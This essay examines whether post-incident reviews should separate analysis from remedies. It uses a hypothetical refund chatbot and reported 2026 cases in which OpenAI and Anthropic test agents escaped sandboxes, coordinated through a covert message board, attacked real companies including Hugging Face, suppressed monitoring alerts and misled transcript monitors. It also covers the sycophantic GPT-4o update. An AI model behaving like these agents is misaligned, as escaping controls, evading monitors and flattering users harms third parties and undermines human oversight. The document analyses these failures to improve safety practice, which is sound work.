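# Separating analysis from remedial action after AI incidents

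## What a post-incident review does and where analysis can be separated from remedies

A post-incident review is an organisation's examination of something that went wrong, held once the immediate danger has passed. Reviewers interview those involved, read logs, hold meetings and write a report. Chemical plants, armies, software companies and now AI developers all do this in some form. The review has to establish what happened, how and why (analysis). It usually also has to lead to a lasting change that makes a repeat less likely or less harmful (remedial action, or a remedy).

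People who run reviews disagree about how closely to link those two jobs. Some want to finish the analysis, or at least hold it in a separate meeting, before anyone proposes a fix, because they expect talk of fixes to cut the analysis short. Others think that arguing over a fix is a good way to test the explanation, and that delay leaves the system exposed. Both sides agree that operators should stop an incident in progress, such as a system leaking data or paying out money, before investigating why it happened. They disagree about who should choose the lasting remedies, when, and on what evidence.

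### What counts as an AI incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm has to have happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, is an "AI hazard". The OECD framework standardises what goes into a report but gives no guidance on how a developer should correct the problem.

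Other definitions include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, also covers "near harm". For an event to count as near harm, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that the AI system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and that something outside the system broke the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't, because the built-in safeguard worked. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't qualify either.

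Legislators are divided in a similar way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, under which a "serious incident" requires realised harm, with California's SB 53, which also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm. For example, SB 53 covers a frontier model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

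The choice of definition matters a great deal for reporting duties but less for a review. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, point out that similar sets of causes precede accidents and near misses, and that the defences present at the time determine which occurs. An investigator therefore has much the same work to do in either case.

### From detection to validation

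An invented case shows what each stage of a post-incident review produces. An online retailer runs a support chatbot, built on another company's language model, that can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. Customers have 30 days to return goods, but over one weekend the chatbot refunds 340 orders that are well past that limit.

Detection means noticing that something has gone wrong and judging roughly how serious it is. On Monday a finance clerk sees that refunds are running at four times the usual rate and opens an incident ticket. People often catch problems before a monitor does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents.

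Containment comes next. The incident guide of the US standards agency NIST, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines it as preventing an incident from expanding. The retailer's duty engineer withdraws the chatbot's permission to issue refunds and routes requests to staff. This stops the losses, even though she does not know why the chatbot misbehaved.

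Preserving evidence means securing the records an investigator will need before anyone alters or deletes them. In this case, those records are the weekend's conversations, the chatbot's standing instructions, the model version, and the returns policy as it read on Saturday, with its edit history. Sidhu and colleagues would add organisational records, such as who approved the $200 limit and what they assumed about the risk. This step is easy to skip, and a colleague who tidies up the policy page on Monday morning may then overwrite the most useful evidence.

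Analysis turns those records into a timeline of the incident and an explanation of what caused it. The retailer's investigators find that on Friday an employee added a holiday extension, for gifts only, to the returns page. The software that looks up policy text for the chatbot cut the passage in the wrong place and left out the words "gifts only". The refund tool did not independently check order dates, and nobody was watching refund totals over the weekend.

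A recommendation is a proposed remedy, ideally one that addresses a particular finding. The investigators suggest adding a date check to the refund tool, setting up an automatic alert on refund totals, and lowering the limit to $50. Somebody with authority and a budget then has to decide which remedies to adopt. The head of customer support accepts the date check and the alert but rejects the lower limit because it would send too many routine requests to her staff. The two accepted remedies become action items, the software industry's name for remedies that have an owner and usually a deadline.

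Implementation means putting the chosen remedies in place. Here, engineers write the date check and release it. Validation means checking later whether a remedy has had its intended effect. The retailer might replay the weekend's conversations against the changed system and then watch refund totals for a few months. A closed ticket shows only that somebody did the work. NATO, for example, uses the phrase "lesson learned" only for a remedy that has been validated.

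Organisations tend to be better at the early stages of learning from incidents than at the late ones. Drupsteen and colleagues divided the process into 11 steps, from reporting to evaluation, and surveyed safety professionals in seven Dutch sectors. Of the 303 whose answers they analysed, 98% said their organisation had formal arrangements for reporting incidents, 74% for analysing them and 53% for evaluating the actions taken. Evaluation was also the most common answer when the researchers asked for the main bottleneck, with 20% of answers, just ahead of reporting with 19%. Respondents commented that evaluation often went no further than confirming that someone had carried out the remedy.

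The researchers also multiplied the shares of respondents who thought that each of four broad stages worked well in practice (65% for investigation and analysis, 60% for planning, 51% for carrying out the plan, 38% for evaluation) and concluded that organisations used under 10% of their "learning potential". That figure calls for caution because the share of professionals who approve of a stage doesn't measure the share of lessons retained through it. The decline across the stages is more believable than the final number, and it suggests that a perfect analysis would still leave much of the problem unsolved.

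In real incidents, the stages overlap. NIST's 2012 guide presented incident response as a cycle in which formal post-incident work identified improvements to use in preparing for the next incident. Nelson and colleagues replaced that model in 2025. They write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and that organisations should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. They also tell responders to remedy root causes before putting restored systems back into production. If the retailer wants chatbot refunds working again by Friday, it therefore needs at least one remedy by then, even if the analysis is unfinished.

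Containment can also become a remedy without anyone having chosen it. Nelson and colleagues allow for containment measures that last for hours, for two weeks or permanently. If the retailer never restores the chatbot's refund permission, the duty engineer's emergency step becomes company policy, even though she took it before anyone knew the cause. A rule that analysis must precede remedies would do little to prevent this unless it also required someone to revisit the emergency measures.

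### Causes, blame and trustworthy records

A root cause is one whose removal should prevent the incident from happening again. A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it alone. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD's reporting framework includes a similar distinction between a direct cause and a contributing factor.

Many analysts doubt that a complex failure has a single root cause, and the refund case shows why. The truncated policy text did damage only because the refund tool didn't check dates, and the missing check had done no damage until the text changed. An alert on Saturday morning would have kept the loss small. A team that calls the page edit the root cause will probably write a rule for people who edit pages, while a team that chooses the missing check will write code. Because a root cause is defined as something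 whose removal prevents a repeat, naming one partly chooses the remedy. Listing contributing factors commits a team less, because it can list six and leave open which to act on.

Use of the term "root cause" varies even inside one company. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article for software practitioners, describes three months spent observing 12 engineers at a firm that both wrote and ran its own software. Developers used the term twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. The same research included review templates from across the industry, a few of which contained a reminder that root cause does not exist.

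In a blameless review, participants look for the conditions that made an action seem reasonable at the time, and do not use the findings to punish the person who took it. The practical reason is that frightened people keep quiet, and Drupsteen and colleagues list a no-blame culture among the conditions for getting incidents reported. In *The Howie Guide to Post-Incident Investigations*, Maguire, Jones and Huerta Granda prefer the term "blame-aware", because they think people tend to blame and a group does better to admit this and move past it than to deny it. Blame also matters when choosing remedies. If the retailer's first action item is to retrain the employee who edited the returns page, that employee will feel blamed, even if the meeting's ground rules prohibit blame.

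A post-incident review needs reliable records. Information assurance means keeping incident information accurate, complete and authentic, available to the people who need it and closed to those who should not have it. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to protect incident data from tampering, keep its origin clear, and let only authorised staff see the response records. The retailer's chat logs contain customers' names and purchases, so not everyone at the review should read them in full. The team that maintains the refund tool should not be able to edit the log of what the tool did. Legal reporting deadlines can also reduce accuracy by forcing a company to name a likely cause before it has checked.

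### Where the line can fall

Many organisations don't separate analysis from remedies. Drupsteen and colleagues followed their survey with case studies of three large Dutch companies, in chemicals, energy and waste, and transport, and found that the steps from analysis to action planning were "hardly ever separately organised". Proposed actions seemed to come straight from the analysis, usually without anyone ranking the problems first. Three companies are too few to generalise from, but software engineers will recognise the pattern. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* describes the typical review as a one-hour meeting that begins with what happened and turns to fixes when somebody notices that ten minutes remain, or when the conversation has become uncomfortable. The article also cites survey data in which 91% of respondents saw gathering and recording remedies as the main purpose of such meetings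 and the resulting documents.

People who want to separate analysis from remedies divide the two at different points. One way is to separate understanding the incident from proposing fixes, by holding a meeting for each at different times. The retailer would hold one meeting on how the refunds happened, where suggesting fixes would not be allowed, and another some days later on what to change. The same people might attend both. Maguire and colleagues define a review meeting and an action items meeting as different events, though they allow the action items meeting to be part of a longer meeting.

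An organization can also separate authority by letting investigators recommend remedies while someone else decides which to adopt. The investigators may discuss remedies from the first day and recommend as many as they like. The retailer did this when the head of customer support turned down the $50 limit. Because the investigators don't control the budget, they don't have to trim their findings to fit it. However, the person who decides may know the incident only from a written summary.

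The separation can also be between investigators and the people who own the system, which requires separate organisations. An outside body examines the failure because the owners have reasons, conscious or not, to prefer some explanations to others. With AI systems, it is not always obvious who the owners are. The retailer owns the refund tool and wrote the returns policy, but another company trained the model and may be the only party able to examine it. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single actor in such a chain can see every sign of harm. An investigator independent of the retailer would still need the model developer's cooperation, and might need to be independent of the developer too.

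An organisation can adopt any one of these separations without the others. An outside investigator may discuss fixes with the engineers from the first interview onward, and an in-house team may always hold separate meetings for analysis and remedies while its own manager runs both and makes every decision. The retailer therefore couldn't use evidence that outside investigators find more causes to decide whether to split its Monday meeting in two.

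## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: fixes made before and after the analysis

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a command line.) Days earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its agents had broken into one of its internal services. Its staff fixed the faults they found and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet. The case is weaker evidence for putting analysis before remedies than it first appears.

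Most of the public record comes from OpenAI. Its technical report of 26 August gives the fullest account, and a shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is franker about mistakes in the company's response. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own study of the models' behaviour.

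### Warnings in May and June

The tests that went wrong were runs of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet. It left off the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the most the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages through Artifactory, a storage service made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which had internet access only for that purpose.

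The first warnings came from training runs. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they had an improvised message board, even though they were supposed to work alone. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't explain in either document what that team did next.

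On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day after detecting scans of the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and, judging by the report's wording, saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. They seem to have missed the stolen administrator rights. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the agents remained active in Artifactory for another week.

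OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps hacking-like behaviour looked normal during a hacking test, but that is a guess. A rush to fix things can't explain the 27 June decision, since OpenAI mentions no fix at that point. The responders had found the message board, and they or their colleagues judged that it didn't matter enough to stop the run.

### The July fixes and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked Artifactory out. Responders who were restoring it on 5 July noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. This time they found the break-in: an unauthorised user account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after they had opened the incident.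 (The companion post lists the rebuild under 8 July, but the detailed log in the report puts it on 6 July.)

OpenAI's fixes addressed the faults. It removed the login the agents had shared, blocked the route they had used to become administrators, limited the requests they could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, although OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone treated them as a test of the fixes. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

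The leaders of the response knew that agents had taken over Artifactory, and they had found and closed a route to administrator rights. According to the report, they did not know that the message board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. The rebuild wiped the board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. This removed the most telling evidence from the running system before the leaders knew about it. Later investigators could still examine it because responders had preserved the old storage.

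At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the public internet through Artifactory again. OpenAI attributes this second escape to a separate flaw that it hadn't known about. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board in the rebuilt service. Some of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board and the first internet route were open, and rebuilding Artifactory could not undo whatever the model had learned during that training.

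### The break-in and the second containment

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents looking for answers to ExploitGym tasks combined such credentials with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it, and OpenAI also offers the public a version of that model with stronger safeguards.

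Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer checking whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. The responders had no reason to connect any of this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

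OpenAI then contained the agents much more broadly. It blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access for the agents' workloads, and eventually removed Artifactory from their environment. By 23 July it had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The fixes of 5 and 6 July had mostly closed particular routes, but these later steps didn't depend on knowing exactly how the agents had got out.

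OpenAI again changed its systems before the analysis was finished. In its first public notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described strict new controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while the investigation continued. This time, though, it kept the dangerous evaluation switched off in the meantime.

### Would finishing the analysis first have helped?

The events of July seem to make a clear case for doing the analysis first. OpenAI patched the flaw it had found, restarted the evaluations, and had a worse incident within a week. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations off until someone could explain what agents had been doing in Artifactory since May, those runs could not have reached Hugging Face.

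But patching and restarting were separate decisions. The patches of 5 and 6 July fixed real vulnerabilities, and postponing them would have protected nobody. The harmful decision was to restart on 7 July. OpenAI's responders could reasonably have believed that they had already remedied the root cause, which the NIST guide recommends doing before a restart. Their explanation, which fit what they could see, was that a flaw had given agents administrator rights, the agents had overloaded the service, and the flaw was now fixed. Requiring responders to finish the analysis before restarting only holds them back if they suspect that it is unfinished.

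It is also hard to say when such an analysis would be finished. The technical report came 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, and the wider investigation continued after that. In early October, OpenAI was still working through about 50 petabytes of data on its agents' activity and expected this to take months, according to SGGP's *OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*, a Vietnamese newspaper report. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations, though a notice didn't necessarily mean that agents had broken in. A company that delayed every fix until that review ended would have left known security holes open for months.

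Failure to escalate better explains the restart. Two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board before July, but the leaders handling the outage hadn't heard about it from either. They could have learned about it from the findings of 27 June, without weeks of new analysis. OpenAI accepts much of this. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the companion post that they "should" have.

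This explanation does not fit the events of 27 June, when the warning reached responders and they let the run continue. Someone who receives a warning can still misjudge what it means. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring signs and missing them are different failures, and better reporting lines would fix only the second.

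David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, criticised the company's "boundless optimism" about solving problems as they arise. His essay is quoted in MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the Guardian. The restart fits that description, but Robinson was writing about the company's culture in general and did not describe what happened on 7 July.

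The other rival explanation is that the July patches failed because of the second flaw, which was still unknown. Even a perfect analysis of the June break-in might have missed it, because investigators mostly reconstruct the routes an intruder has already used. On this view, the patches would have failed even if OpenAI had finished its analysis first. But the unknown flaw doesn't explain why OpenAI relied on patches. Someone who knew that the agents had spent weeks looking for ways out and telling one another what they found would have expected them to look for another, and might have removed their access to Artifactory altogether, as OpenAI did after 20 July. That remedy also works against flaws that nobody has found yet.

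The incident therefore supports a narrower rule than "analyse first". Before restarting, OpenAI needed to ask what the agents had been trying to do and whether they would try again, as well as how they had got in. Those questions might have come up in a separate analysis meeting, or in an argument over the patch if somebody had asked whether it would stop an agent that was looking for another vulnerability. OpenAI describes neither kind of discussion, so we can't tell from this case which would have worked better.

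### How the August report connects findings to remedies

OpenAI sets out its remedies in a four-part plan and introduces most of them by naming the weakness they address. One of the main tools is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. The table separates the remedies OpenAI described on 26 August as already in force from those it described as still under way.

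| Part of the plan | Finding | In force | Still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research security | Agents without direct internet access reached it through a shared service | Technical controls that bar high-risk work from the open internet | More isolated sandboxes; continuous automated attack tests; a tool for halting evaluations across the company |
| Monitoring | Chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations | Monitoring of all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, that involve tools and models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level | Monitoring of all work in which a model has tools; automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert |
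| Alignment | Agents cheated, persisted at seemingly impossible tasks and cooperated without permission | Wider use of training methods already in development | Rewards for stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Incident response | Staff did not escalate early signs | Automated alerts that page researchers and security engineers | Rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who may approve a restart |

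The plan is easier to follow than many corporate responses because a reader can usually trace a remedy back to a fact. However, under the heading "Changes made", OpenAI includes measures that it is still developing and an incident response protocol that it describes in the future tense. It gives no deadlines for most of the unfinished measures and names no owners, so an outsider can't track them as action items.

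One fix addresses the kind of decision made on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is uncertain whether this rule would have applied that day, because OpenAI wrote it for its chain-of-thought monitors and the June alert came from a different tool.

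The fourth part of the plan addresses the failures that allowed the restart, and its findings are the least detailed. OpenAI reports what the on-call staff advised on 27 June but not what they thought they were looking at, whom they told or what consequences stopping the run would have had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the report contains no OpenAI employee's reasoning. A blameless review would start from that reasoning. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or time, and each would call for a different remedy.

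OpenAI said in the report that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and evaluation, and that the results would lead to further improvements. It therefore announced new escalation rules before it had finished studying why escalation had failed. That was probably sensible, since the weakness was obvious and the rules can change later.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has completed or published that review. On 16 November, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported a statement to the Associated Press in which a company spokesperson listed OpenAI's main steps since July. The spokesperson mentioned technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals. He didn't mention a review of the response process, though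 he may not have meant the list to be complete.

### Whether the remedies worked

OpenAI published some evidence for its remedies with the plan. It calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In another test, the software and standing instructions that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These results are encouraging, but both come from OpenAI and concern an incident it had already studied. It had also tuned the monitors for its retrospective reviews to recognise the behaviour seen in July. Validating the remedies requires evidence that they work against behaviour nobody has yet described.

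Within four weeks, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press gave a different reason for the pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), and linked it to incidents over the summer. It also reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

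If the 20 September run was under the August controls, one of the plan's central remedies, keeping agents off the open internet, had failed at least once. OpenAI responded better than in June, when on-call staff let a run continue after finding something worse. This time it stopped the run and paused other work. The pause is also an admission that the August safeguards were not enough for the company's strongest models. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since lifted the pause.

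MK.ru also reported that around the same time, OpenAI postponed the release of its next model because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The delay shows more caution about releases, but not whether the sandboxes and monitors were working.

According to the attorney general's account, which Boone relays, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The second part of the August plan depends on those alerts reaching someone. But Boone doesn't report when the agents did this, so it may have happened before OpenAI extended its monitoring.

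The largest number in the case has the same problem. The attorney general writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News's account of the complaint. Without dates, that count can't show whether the remedies worked. If OpenAI published the number of incidents and the amount of testing before and after 26 August, outsiders could make at least a rough comparison.

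OpenAI and the state disagree about how much the company has shared. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem, and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and maintains that the company has not answered its detailed questions. Neither account has been tested at trial yet.

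The lawsuit also gives a court some say over the remedies. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from practices he considers unlawful. He also complains that OpenAI has obstructed the state's efforts to "determine appropriate fixes". If he wins on the present record, the court will have to choose remedies to prevent similar incidents before anyone outside OpenAI has a full account of what happened.

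## How other AI developers' incident reports connect causes to remedies

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed reviews of three other incidents in 2025 and 2026. Each time, the company acted before it could fully explain what had happened, then learned something that changed or added to its remedies. Acting early did little visible harm. Trusting an early explanation too much was a bigger problem, and Anthropic had to correct its early explanation in both of its incidents.

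### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff watched the early reactions for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

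For this containment, they only had to know that the update was responsible and that the old version still worked.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It gave the cause in a sentence or two, saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and add guardrails for honesty. It also planned more user testing before releases, wider evaluations, and a choice of personalities for ChatGPT. When the software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's next explanation, he recalled having called this one "relatively thin".

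That successor, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and describes the training in more detail. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal had probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without each change in turn, so this explanation remains a plausible hypothesis.

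OpenAI's explanation of the release decision is firmer. Results looked good in the standard tests and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of real users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users seemed to like it. OpenAI calls that decision "the wrong call". Its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in has no comparable account of why staff let the tests continue.

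The longer analysis changed the remedies. OpenAI now said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when its metrics were good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and announce even small updates. User testing and wider evaluations carried over from the first list, though OpenAI now described the user testing as an optional "alpha" phase.

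None of the new remedies changed the training. The second account names the feedback signal as a likely contributor but lists no remedy for it. The only relevant remedy is the first account's general promise to revise how OpenAI uses feedback. Neither account says whether the company removed the signal.

OpenAI therefore got its most useful new remedies by asking why it had released the model. Those remedies would help even if OpenAI's theory about the reward signals is wrong, because a good test for sycophancy should catch the behaviour whatever its cause.

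It is less certain that three more days of analysis produced the change. OpenAI may have known about the testers' doubts on 29 April and left them out, or public criticism may have prompted a fuller account. Either way, the company would have changed what it was willing to publish, but its understanding may have stayed much the same.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults with overlapping effects:

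- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model from 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.
- A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A change to the software that picks each next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The system then sometimes discarded the most probable word.

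Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September and began releasing a fix for the routing error on 4 September. That day it also reversed the change that had triggered the compiler bug, but only for Haiku 3.5. A status notice that Willison quoted on 9 September listed the compiler bug as resolved. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the bug had also affected Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change there too, and later did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers couldn't reproduce the bug there.

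The compiler bug went back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable word at a setting where it should always have chosen that word. They added a workaround. The following August, they traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Different parts of the calculation rounded differently, so they could rank different words first. The engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and released it without the workaround on 26 August, because they believed they had dealt with the root cause.

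The mismatch was real, but there was a second fault. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable words, and under some conditions this method returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding those errors, and removing it exposed users to them.

In this case, a fix based on an incomplete explanation made the product worse, which someone could cite as a reason to finish the analysis before choosing remedies. But the engineers had good reason to think their analysis was finished, because they had a short piece of code that reproduced the precision problem and an explanation that fit it. And a crude workaround, installed by people who didn't yet understand the problem, had protected users for eight months.

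Removing the workaround separately from the rewrite, for a small share of traffic, would have been safer. That still might not have been enough, because Anthropic already tested changes on small groups first, and its evaluations had missed the decline that users noticed.

Most of the remedies in the Anthropic postmortem follow from its findings. The company replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It added an automatic check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive quality tests, and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Privacy controls had kept engineers from reading many of the faulty conversations, so the company also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening those controls.

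One finding is matched less closely to a remedy. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Anthropic writes that it had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes. Better tools for investigating complaints might help, but the postmortem doesn't explain how.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents of 2026

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar escapes. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

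In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model attacked an unrelated company after losing contact with its target, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

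In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. The planned remedies were also mostly operational: more monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter checks on vendors. Anthropic also said it would train more on the behaviour Mythos 5 had shown.

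The company then changed a good deal while it was still investigating, as ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* pointed out. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It had moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It had also asked every organisation testing its models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules, several of which match particular findings:

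| What happened | Rule for outside testers |
|---|---|
| The environment had internet access by mistake | No internet access by default, and a check of the configuration before every evaluation |
| The prompt claimed there was no internet access | Phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet |
| The prompt set no limits on where to look | State the permitted targets, actions and networks |
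| Models searched elsewhere when they couldn't reach a target | Confirm beforehand that the task can be solved |
| Nobody noticed during the runs | Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds |

By then, Anthropic had restarted its internal and external cyber evaluations. Like OpenAI in July, it did so before finishing the analysis. The decision was easier to defend because Anthropic had added several layers of protection that didn't depend on knowing why the models behaved as they did.

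### How the later analysis changed Anthropic's remedies

By 31 August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation as preliminary findings. In early September, it published a full alignment assessment and withdrew part of what it had said in July. It now thought the models had read the evidence with a bias that let them carry on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. Anthropic conceded that what Claude said had not justified such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

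The new explanation exposed a weakness in the monitoring that checks transcripts after a run, which Anthropic had extended in August as one of its remedies. When researchers tried a monitor of this kind on the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most serious of the three, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Anthropic said it would make this monitoring harder to mislead, and meanwhile ran an extra check for similar incidents.

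The assessment also gives some reason to question how effective clearer prompts will be. In July, Anthropic thought a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Researchers later inserted a reminder of the limits into the Mythos 5 run, just before harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction present from the start might work better, because the model in this experiment was already well into its attack. But the original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, a long time to rely on one paragraph in a prompt.

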